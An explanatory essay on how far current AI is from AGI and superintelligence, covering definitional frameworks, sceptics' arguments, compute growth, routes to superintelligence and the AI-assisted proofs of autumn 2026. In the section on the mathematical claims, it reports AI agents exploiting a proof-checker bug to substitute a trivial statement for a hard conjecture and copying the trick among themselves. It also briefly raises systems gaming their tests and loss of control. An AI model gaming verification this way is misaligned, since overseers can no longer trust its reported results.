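# How far current AI is from superintelligence, and what the gap says about near-term risk

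## What the distance to superintelligence means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive domains. Researchers disagree about how far today's systems are from either, which matters partly because some of them expect the gravest dangers of AI to arrive with one or the other.

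AI can produce a playable game world, but that is only one task. It is weak evidence of how close AI is to outthinking people, or of whether anyone should feel comforted or worried. The comparison made more sense up to about 2024, when one line of research consisted largely of algorithms that generated simple artificial environments and trained software agents inside them. That description does not fit the general-purpose systems of 2026, which write large programs, produce mathematical proofs and search operating systems for security holes.

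### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 article on military technology. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can stand in for human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's article, coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg, now at Google DeepMind, co-wrote, recounts this history and adds that the field still lacks a clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI.

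AGI already has many definitions. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine attempts to define it or something close to it. Legg and Goertzel meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, but didn't specify which tasks or which people. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI must act largely on its own and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. Gary Marcus's five tests include cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, which requires a robot body. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig thought the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because they could discuss a wide range of topics and attempt a wide range of tasks.

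Morris and colleagues wanted a definition based on what a system can do, not how it does it, so theirs does not require consciousness. It does not require physical tasks either. A system must be able to do the work and to learn new tasks, but it need not be deployed. Morris and colleagues argued, against Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, that breadth is not enough by itself, because a model that attempts any mathematics problem and often gets it wrong is general but does not yet perform well.

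### Performance and generality

The central proposal of "Levels of AGI" is to grade performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Together they make a grid, with five levels of performance above "no AI".

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems, for example | General systems, as of 2023 |
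|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso (since renamed "Exceptional") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess engine Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
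| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated them "Emerging AGI" overall.

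Deep Blue and an early ChatGPT show why the table has two axes, performance and generality. Deep Blue played chess better than nearly every skilled player but could do nothing else. ChatGPT could talk about chess, draft a letter and write a short program, mostly at the level of an unskilled person. Which of the two is more intelligent depends on the axis. Improving Deep Blue's chess would have moved it down a row in the table, but never into the general column. AlphaGo is also narrow. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates it superhuman, while Morris and colleagues rated it virtuoso, but both ratings cover only Go. An algorithm that only generates game levels is narrow too, however good the levels are.

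Two columns are a crude way to record breadth, and later work has tried to refine them. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column for "specialized generalists", with the medical model MedGemini as an early example. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in steps, one of which is operating successfully in most domains of human cognitive tasks.

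The grid also helps translate between people who mean different things by "AGI". Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Level 1, Legg's and Suleyman's at Level 2, and OpenAI's at Level 4. So when someone claims that AGI has arrived, the speaker and the listener can have definitions in mind that are three levels apart. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its new model, Astra, Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions it had arrived years before, and that by others essential faculties were still missing.

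### How high the bar for superintelligence sits

Definitions of ASI also vary, though less widely. Level 5 requires a system to outperform every individual person across most tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a much higher bar, requiring an ASI to outperform large collectives of human experts in virtually every domain of human activity. In the report's thought experiment, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a specialised research field or a large corporation, spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

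The example freezes technology at 2010 because a bar set at "what humans can do" would otherwise keep rising as people's tools improve. In the extreme case, humans could meet any standard by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as the point at which adding a large group of humans to the system no longer improves its results. They decided against this because it might set the bar much higher still and because it could lead people to conclude wrongly that humans would have become obsolete.

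Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system of roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks, and they equate it with Level 2 on Morris and colleagues' scale. The match is loose because Morris and colleagues count only people who have the skill, and the median person who can program is far better at programming than the median person. Genewein and colleagues base their theory on the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. They do not use the score literally, but it lets them treat intelligence as a continuum on which AGI and ASI are two regions far apart, with no need for a sharp threshold at either. A system at expert level on all cognitive tasks, but not above it, would fall between the two.

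### Why anyone compared AI with game worlds

The comparison comes from research on open-ended search, meaning algorithms that keep producing new and varied problems or solutions instead of optimising one fixed goal. The model is biological evolution, which produced intelligence without having it as a goal. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines the idea formally. An observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts and tries to predict later ones. The observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t is ℓ(t, T). The output is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ > T that is harder to predict, so that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if seeing more artifacts always improves prediction, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. An open-ended system satisfies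 both conditions. A television showing random static fails on novelty once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, and one that hops between unrelated channels fails on learnability.

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superintelligence must have this property, since it would have to go on making discoveries. That is a serious reason to connect work on game levels with superintelligence. But the systems researchers were able to build fell far short of that ambition. POET evolved obstacle courses together with agents that could cross them. AdA trained an agent on a space of 25 billion task variants in a 3D world, and the novelty of its behaviour still began to level off after about a month of training. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) had a language model write new training worlds as code, so the worlds were not limited to hand-set parameters such as obstacle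 size. But it used only one physics simulator and trained a separate specialist agent for each task.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) observed that running open-ended search in the real world was too expensive to be practical. They expected anyone with an application in mind to train agents in simulation and then transfer them to the real world, so many of the near-term risks would likely come from failures in the transfer. Their example of this general kind of failure is a robot vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase, having never encountered one in training. Four years later, Hughes and colleagues wrote that state-of-the-art systems operated in "narrow, simulated environments", and warned that understanding the dangers would become critical as AI moved into broader simulations or the real world.

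Neither paper claims that AI as a whole is confined to toy worlds, so neither gives reason to think that serious harm will come only after AI leaves them. Hughes and colleagues were discussing open-ended systems, and the same paper classes the large models behind chatbots as general but *not* open-ended, because they learn from a fixed body of data. Their remark therefore did not cover the models that later became the general-purpose systems of 2026.

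Those systems now do work that looks nothing like an obstacle course. Genewein and colleagues list recent results including a proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the conversion of a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. They cite OpenAI for the proof and the vulnerabilities, so those two results are a developer's claims about its own work. Even if the claims are heavily overstated, they concern real mathematics and real software. General tools can now generate worlds too. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent assembles 3D scenes in the Unreal game engine. It can still fail when a scene needs many objects arranged precisely, and the results are limited mainly by the underlying agent's ability.

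Safety guarantees from virtual tests still often fail to carry over once a robot leaves the lab, according to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026). *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that open-ended systems pose risks of their own and need continuous safety evaluation. These concerns are specific and don't establish how dangerous AI is in general.

### Three quantities

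Arguments about how far away superintelligence is often conflate the distance to AGI, the distance from AGI to superintelligence, and the time until serious harm is possible. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people now say "AGI" to mean what he would call ASI, which eliminates the distance between the two. Morris and colleagues note that some people treat AGI as the marker for extreme risks, which ties the date of harm to the date of AGI by definition. The game-world comparison skips even more steps and goes straight from the quality of a simulated environment to a judgement about danger.

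The distance to AGI depends on what AI still can't do, which is hard to judge by counting what it already does well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent contains. Progress also doesn't have to be steady. Morris and colleagues suspect that a system that gains the ability to learn new skills may reach the next level much faster.

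The distance from AGI to superintelligence is a separate unknown. Genewein and colleagues discuss four possible routes (larger scale, new methods, collectives of many AI agents, and AI that speeds up AI research) and do not commit to a date. Progress might run into the limits of current methods by the end of the decade, or it might accelerate. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because existing models already are. In some domains, then, part of the progress from AGI to superintelligence will happen before AGI arrives, so it is misleading to treat the two as consecutive stages.

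The time until serious harm is possible doesn't necessarily shrink as the other two distances, both gaps in ability, get smaller. It depends on which skills AI systems gain, in what order, who can use them and what safeguards are in place. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Such a system could be dangerous while still well short of AGI. A system can also do damage because it is less capable than its owner supposed, as the vacuum cleaner does with the vase. Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI might be a "normal technology", with effects about as large as the internet's and slow enough for societies to adapt. In that case, a short distance to AGI would not by itself mean that disaster was close.

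## The case that current AI is still far from general intelligence

Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus, Melanie Mitchell, Julian Togelius and Andrej Karpathy are among the best-known people who think AGI is still far off. They agree less about why, so a result that undermines one of their arguments can leave the others unaffected.

LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, argues that predicting text never gives a system a model of the physical world that would let it foresee the results of its own actions, and that it can't plan properly without one. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but become unreliable elsewhere, so he wants to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, worries mostly about measurement, because a machine may pass a hard exam without the other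 abilities that a person who passes it usually has.

Togelius, who studies games at New York University, bases his argument on games that are new to AI systems. Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later ran AI at Tesla, is the closest of the five to the industry's view. He thinks the missing pieces, including lasting memory and reliable agents, can be solved with a lot of work. If a language model planned well in an unfamiliar kitchen, it would seriously undermine LeCun's argument, but for Karpathy it would only mean that progress had come sooner than he expected.

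Two of these researchers also doubt the concept of AGI. NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA* reports that Togelius calls AGI a convenient fiction, and LeCun has proposed dropping it as a goal. This is slightly at odds with saying that AGI is far away, but a person can consistently think both that AI adapts badly to new situations and that no single threshold marks the point where it adapts well enough.

In early 2025, a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, found that 76 percent of respondents from its community thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people who took the survey, 67 percent worked mainly in academia, 19 percent worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions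 on reasoning and only 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76 percent may be a share of fewer than 475 people.

The question was also about scaling alone, so someone who expected a new method to produce AGI within five years could still have answered "very unlikely". Elsewhere in the survey, 61.8 percent thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires, which supports Marcus's position. AAAI published the survey in March 2025, before the general-purpose systems of 2026 existed, so it reflects what researchers believed then.

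### The closed-settings argument

One argument for the long distance runs through much of this writing, and Togelius comes closest to making it in full. With its unstated step filled in, it goes like this:

1. Current AI succeeds where the rules are fixed, feedback is cheap and examples are plentiful.
2. People show general intelligence where none of these holds.
3. Skill gained in the first kind of setting doesn't carry over to the second.
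4. So AI's success in closed settings says little about how far it is from AGI.

Skeptics can accept AI's most impressive results and still argue that they show little about general intelligence. *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, NYU Tandon's summary of a paper by Togelius and colleagues, treats programming as a kind of game, with clear rules, a well-defined goal and almost immediate feedback on whether the code works. On this account, AI has mastered programming because developers trained it extensively on that one game. Fletcher and Khan (2026) make the same distinction in *Pathways to AGI*, between the "closed worlds" where most benchmarks operate and the open world that claims about AGI imply.

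Premise 1 is empirical, and unfamiliar games test it well because they keep the fixed rules and quick feedback but remove the examples. Results from 2025 mostly supported the premise. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) found that general-purpose language models often lack tactical foresight when they play directly, and that they do poorly on new games absent from their training data. In *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), Li, Lin and colleagues built a benchmark of arcade-style games using a game description language, so that researchers can keep adding new games before models memorize the old ones. Togelius, a co-author, said of language models' performance on an updated game benchmark, "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them," in an interview for NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*

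That verdict is dated because NYU Tandon's summary of the games paper came out before the September 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games. Those scores showed that AI had improved sharply since the spring, so a shortage of examples is at least a smaller obstacle than it was.

The three conditions don't reliably predict success either. Reading an analog clock has fixed rules, and a simple program could draw any number of labelled clock faces. Yet the best model in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) read analog clocks correctly only 50.1 percent of the time, against 90.1 percent for people. Perhaps developers hadn't trained models for this task, but then the premise is a less interesting claim about what they choose to train for.

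Premise 2 is mostly a matter of definition, and no experiment can settle which definition is right. Fletcher and Khan write that human intelligence often shows most clearly when people meet conflicting goals, partial information and ambiguous norms without warning. This seems right about a lot of life, but "none of these holds" is too strong. Children learn to speak from years of examples. Mathematicians work under rules as fixed as those of chess, and nobody concludes that mathematics takes no general intelligence. People who define AGI by economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter does, will count a good deal of closed-setting work directly toward it, while those who follow François Chollet in defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills will count much less.

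The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and the evidence on it is mixed. Agents that learn a single game by trial and error can fail when someone merely shifts the colours or positions on the screen, as NYU Tandon notes. Language models are less brittle. *Code World Models* describes a case where a skill does carry over. A language model receives a written description of a game and a few recorded plays, then writes a Python program that reproduces the legal moves, what each move changes, what the players can see, how they score and when play ends. A planning algorithm like those used for chess can then search the program for good moves. So a model that plays a new game badly can still use its programming skill to help a computer play it.

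This works because a game has rules that fit into a program, and it is much less clear that anyone could write such a program for a hospital ward. Premise 3 wrongly treats the boundary between open and closed settings as fixed, when people and AI can move it by building simulators or writing tests. The practical question is how many open settings they can turn into closed ones this way.

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that we can learn little from success in closed settings about how far away AGI is, so it could still be near. To show that it is far away, the sceptics have to name particular abilities that AI lacks and give some reason to think they will be hard to supply.

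### Learning that persists after training

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little. The weights normally stop changing when the developer releases the model. The model can still pick up an invented notation or a user's preferences from the text in a conversation, but doing so doesn't change its weights. A model with frozen weights therefore doesn't improve from one conversation to the next the way an employee does after working out the cause of a mistake.

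Current AI models lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use. The obvious fix is to keep training the model during use, but changing its weights to fit new material can damage what it has already learned, a problem researchers have known about for decades. Continued training would also change the model after its developer had tested it.

According to NYU Tandon, Togelius and colleagues propose that a general game-playing AI should learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure or massive simulation. They think language models have no mechanism for building up and refining knowledge over an interaction that long. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post, goes further and argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly and efficiently.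 If so, a developer could add skills to a model forever without getting closer to AGI.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025), another forum post, lists continual learning as one of six unsolved problems, along with hierarchical planning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them, which is hard to believe for reliability at least. Stanford HAI reports that agents' accuracy on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose from roughly 12 percent to 66.3 percent, within about six points of people. That is progress, though an agent that fails a third of the time is still not reliable.

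The lack of continual learning is the stronger example, though there are ways around it. The software around a model can save notes and show them to the model next time. This works well for facts, such as which currency a client wants on its invoices, but less obviously for skills that people can't put into words. Developers also keep releasing models trained on newer material, so the product improves even though no single copy learns from its work. How many jobs these substitutes are good enough for is an empirical question, and the answer matters more to how far AI is from general intelligence than whether a model's weights are frozen.

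### Physical understanding

AAAI's chapter on embodied AI, meaning agents that perceive and act in the physical world, supports LeCun's objection. The chapter argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge that writers assume their readers share, and that watching video doesn't teach an agent how to act. A passive learner typically picks up correlations, while an agent that can push a glass and see what happens can test and revise its beliefs about causes.

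In its chapter, AAAI grants that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes, and it sees no intrinsic obstacle so far to embodied agents of human-level ability. Models also seem able to learn some physics from video alone. According to Stanford HAI, researchers examined more than 18,000 videos generated by Google DeepMind's Veo 3 and found that the model could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without being trained on either. These results don't show whether Veo 3 could work out how hard a robot should squeeze a paper cup.

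Stanford HAI names data as the biggest constraint on robots. Language models learn from billions of pages of text, while each piece of robot data requires a physical robot or a high-fidelity simulation, both of which are slow and expensive. This is a good reason to expect robots to lag behind chatbots, though the lag is less certain to last decades because better simulators would lower the cost of data.

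### Reliable action in unpredictable places

The AI Index contrasts robots' 89.4 percent success rate on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with their 12 percent success rate on household tasks. Both figures come from simulations. The Index's label for the second set, "real household tasks", is misleading because the 12 percent comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, which the same chapter describes as a simulation benchmark.

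The tasks differ mainly in length and complexity. The RLBench figure is an average over 18 short tasks, such as picking up or stacking objects, with 100 demonstrations for each. The best method scored about 48 percent in 2022. BEHAVIOR-1K has 1,000 activities, which its designers chose by asking people what they wanted robots to do around the house. The 2025 contest used 50 of them at full length, in a simulator that Stanford's *Call for Participation* (2025) describes as realistic. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) shows that the winning team completed 12.4 percent of its attempts on the held-out test. With partial credit for partly finished chores, it scored about 26 percent.

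Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. If a robot got each step right 89.4 percent of the time and its failures were independent, it would finish a 19-step chore only about 12 percent of the time. The two benchmarks use different tasks and methods, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a drop of this size needn't mean that some special ingredient is missing. Accumulated errors probably aren't the only cause, however. Robot Learning Collective's *Winning BEHAVIOR 1K Challenge* reports that the winning system nearly solved some tasks and failed others in all ten trials.

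The 12 percent figure is good evidence that robots could not do long chores dependably in November 2025, even in a simulated house. It doesn't measure performance in a real house, which would presumably be worse. The figure may also soon be out of date. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) doubles the number of tasks to 100 and supplies 20,000 human demonstrations, with the winners due to be announced on 4 November 2026.

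### Abilities that have since appeared

The main reply to the sceptics is that AI has already acquired several abilities that people once listed as missing. Driving is a good example because it looks unlike a closed setting. Other people break the rules of the road, and a mistake can kill someone. Dangerous situations are also rare, so examples are scarce where they matter most. For years, driverless cars were the standard example of unmet promises about AI.

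By late 2025 Waymo was running about 2,500 robotaxis in the United States and giving around 450,000 rides a week, according to Stanford HAI. Apollo Go, a Chinese service owned by Baidu, gave an estimated 11 million fully driverless rides that year, up 175 percent from 2024. The cars drive on real streets, though mostly in places with good weather, and people can take over remotely when necessary.

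A robotaxi can't play a new video game at all, but it copes with a fair amount of real-world unpredictability. This counts against NYU Tandon's inference from the games paper that an AI that can't handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world.

Sceptics can answer that driving is one skill, and that automating it took many years and much specialised engineering. Karpathy, who worked on self-driving, argues that raising reliability from 90 to 99 percent takes about as much work as raising it from 99 to 99.9, so an impressive demonstration can come many years before a dependable product.

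A harder test for the sceptics would be a single system that does many physical jobs in places it has never seen. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has built models that fold laundry and do other chores on different robots without retraining for each task. Stanford HAI considers this technology to be still at the research stage, with a wide gap between performance in controlled settings and in the real world. If such models start doing ordinary chores in unfamiliar homes, LeCun's argument and the third premise of the closed-settings argument will look much weaker. Mitchell could still ask how the robots did the chores and whether the same method would work for anything else.

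## The case that the remaining distance is short

Many of the people who expect superintelligence soon either work at the companies trying to build it or used to. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI was starting to speed up its own development across the industry. In October 2025, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki said that superintelligence might be less than ten years away. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts of AI progress.

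The claim grew more urgent in November 2026. On the 19th, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Soon afterwards, in a post that Common Dreams covered, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". He thought forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human ability, and he warned that people might lose control of them. Hinton had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, but that is a deadline for legislation and is compatible with superintelligence arriving several years later.

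Amodei, Pachocki and Wang have a commercial interest in the claim, because investors will pay more for a company that seems close to building something so powerful. According to Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the same week that an employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

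It is less obvious why a company would profit from asking for a slowdown. In his essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between rivals on the pace of progress, and international cooperation, though Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Wang asked the whole industry to leave its "default path", but Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down. Hinton and Kokotajlo went further and gave up their jobs. Some critics reject the premise, including the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who says there is no risk of superintelligence arriving and that the danger lies in the people who control the software.

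### The argument

The first reason to think the distance is short is that general-purpose models, unlike Deep Blue and AlphaGo, now contribute to unrelated fields. Besides the mathematics and software mentioned earlier, Genewein and colleagues list faster ways to multiply matrices, better chip circuits and new uses for existing drugs. Different systems produced these results, often with special software around the model, so the list is better evidence that this kind of system is broad than that any single system is. Still, developers no longer need to invent a new kind of AI for each field.

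Computing power and algorithms, the main inputs to AI, keep improving fast. If these improvements have made AI more capable so far, further improvements should make it more capable still, unless something prevents it.

No known barrier would stop AI at human level. Unlike people, computers can run faster, hold more in working memory, and copy a trained system along with everything it has learned. The theoretical upper limit is AIXI, a hypothetical agent that does best on average over all computable tasks. Nobody can build AIXI because it is not computable, but algorithms that approximate it improve with more computing power. This shows that there is plenty of room for AI to surpass people, but not that current methods can get it there. Genewein and colleagues call their own theoretical case for those methods incomplete and inconclusive.

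Finally, progress could continue even if no single system became much smarter than a person. A company could run millions of human-level systems, each many times faster than a human worker. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence.

The weakness in this case is that none of it establishes a date. AI could take fifty years to reach human level, even if it then passes that level without stopping. Whether the distance is short depends on how fast the inputs grow and how much they improve AI's abilities.

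### How fast the inputs grow

Genewein and colleagues combine the inputs into "effective compute", the computing power available for AI adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies invest about 2.5 times as much in hardware, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of about 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10 to be conservative.

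The table shows the result if this growth continues, and how much that result depends on the assumptions. The sixfold rate for algorithms is a higher estimate that they also cite.

| Assumption | Growth per year | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 10 times | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |
| Spending stops growing | 4 times | About 1,000 times | About 1 million times |
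| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 22.5 times | About 5.8 million times | About 33 trillion times |

With 10 billion times as much effective compute, companies could run 10 billion copies of a model for every one they can run today, which is more copies than there are people on Earth. Even if spending stopped growing, a computing job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

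The ten-year figure of 10 billion is very hard to believe, though, because it requires investment to grow 2.5 times a year, or about 9,500 times in a decade. If companies were spending only $100 billion a year on AI hardware today, they would be spending about $950 trillion a year in ten years, several times the size of the world economy. AI would have to make the economy grow explosively to pay for that. The five-year figure also requires a large increase in spending, about a hundredfold. If spending stays flat, the ten-year figure is still a factor of a million, which is much easier to defend.

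Ability may not grow in proportion to compute. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold each year, so that after t years it is C = 10^t, a 10-billion-fold increase over a decade. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, then ability is log₁₀ C = t, and AI gains one step a year, or ten over the decade. If ability grows as C^0.1, it increases tenfold over the decade. If it is proportional to compute, it increases 10-billion-fold. Genewein and colleagues think any of these patterns is possible. Researchers have predicted the performance of larger models quite well from that of smaller ones, but such predictions sometimes fail.

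Chess shows why adding raw computing power may help less than expected. An engine that tried every possible line of play would run out of computing power long before it matched the best engines, which play well because they skip unpromising moves. Developers might also spend much of the new compute on experiments and simulations, or on bigger models that cost more to run.

*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) argues that compute can't fix an unreliable environment. In its example, an agent that buys supplies in six steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, completes the purchase only 53 percent of the time. But this calculation allows no retries. If the agent could notice each failure and try once more with the same chance of success, each step would succeed 99 percent of the time and the whole purchase about 94 percent. So extra compute helps when mistakes are visible and reversible,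 but not after the agent has paid the wrong supplier. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces, and they argue that commercial supply platforms are especially good places to train and use agents.

### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, which developers could follow at the same time.

Scaling, which means building larger models with more data and computing power, is the only route to superintelligence with a track record to extrapolate from. It could stall if companies run short of money, chips or energy, or if they use up the supply of good human writing, which may happen later this decade. Models can write their own training data, but training on it carelessly can make them worse. Simulations and practice tasks may be a better source.

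Current methods might also reach a ceiling. One proposed reason is an "abstraction barrier", meaning that models trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton, would develop general relativity.

A second route is a new paradigm, such as a different architecture or training method. Nobody can forecast such a discovery. A new method may also look unimpressive until someone tries it at great scale, which is expensive, and the method may not suit existing chips and software.

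Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. Sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that if effective compute grows tenfold annually, a company could multiply its artificial researchers by 18 in little more than a year. Without spending more, the company would have only the fourfold annual growth and would need about two years. The new researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

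AI could also become superintelligent as a collective, with many agents organised like a corporation or a market. A coordinating agent could talk to every worker directly, so the group would need fewer layers of management than a human company. But each agent needs computing power and energy, larger groups spend more effort on coordination, and copies of one model may reason too similarly. Today's groups of agents often gain from working in parallel, with little real specialisation. Working this way is good for searching thousands of possible proofs but may help less with a problem that doesn't divide into parts.

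The last route is recursive self-improvement. AI can improve its successors by writing better code and designing better chips, by producing tools and training data that save later effort, or by dividing work among specialists. If each gain made the next one come sooner, growth could be faster than exponential, but we have no historical precedent for predicting how long that would last. The need for experiments and chip factories would slow it down. Gains from repeated self-training also often level off, as they did for the game-playing program AlphaZero. Self-improvement also requires a reliable way to tell whether a new system is better, and researchers don't yet have a practical test of *general* ability above human level. Without one, developers could spend enormous effort on systems that only exploit flaws in their tests.

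Governments or companies could deliberately slow progress on all four routes, perhaps after a serious accident, though competition would pressure them not to. Genewein and colleagues leave open which obstacles will matter. Their work is therefore good evidence that the remaining distance could be short, but much weaker evidence that it is.

### The mathematical claims of autumn 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem. The proof shows that the equations of motion for a fluid under an outside force can break down in finite time. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives a reported cost of $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. If costs fell fourfold a year, the same run would cost about $15,000 in five years.

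The mathematician Alex Kontorovich has since described the Navier–Stokes problem as solved, though one expert's remark is weaker evidence than a published check. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so the manuscripts should not all be counted as confirmed theorems. Genewein and colleagues also mention a proposed proof of a conjecture about quantum computing and "candidate refutations" of a well-known conjecture about how hard some logic problems are.

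The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better supported. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and states that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November 2026. He had worked on it with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

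A computer can approve a valid proof of the wrong statement, and AI agents have exploited this. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which one agent found a bug in a proof checker that let it replace a hard conjecture with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Checking the Riemann proof therefore required examining the statement as well as the logic.

They did both within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false proof.

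Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, a family related to the zeta function, and "generalised Riemann hypothesis" here means only that. Sutherland ran his checks with Anthropic's own coding tool, but the checkers are ordinary programs, and dozens of other people compiled the proof successfully.

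By 4 December 2026 there was little reason to doubt that the proof was correct, and people were coming to understand it. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reported that one team had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. MeteoWeb reports that the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published a six-page account of the central argument on 2 December.

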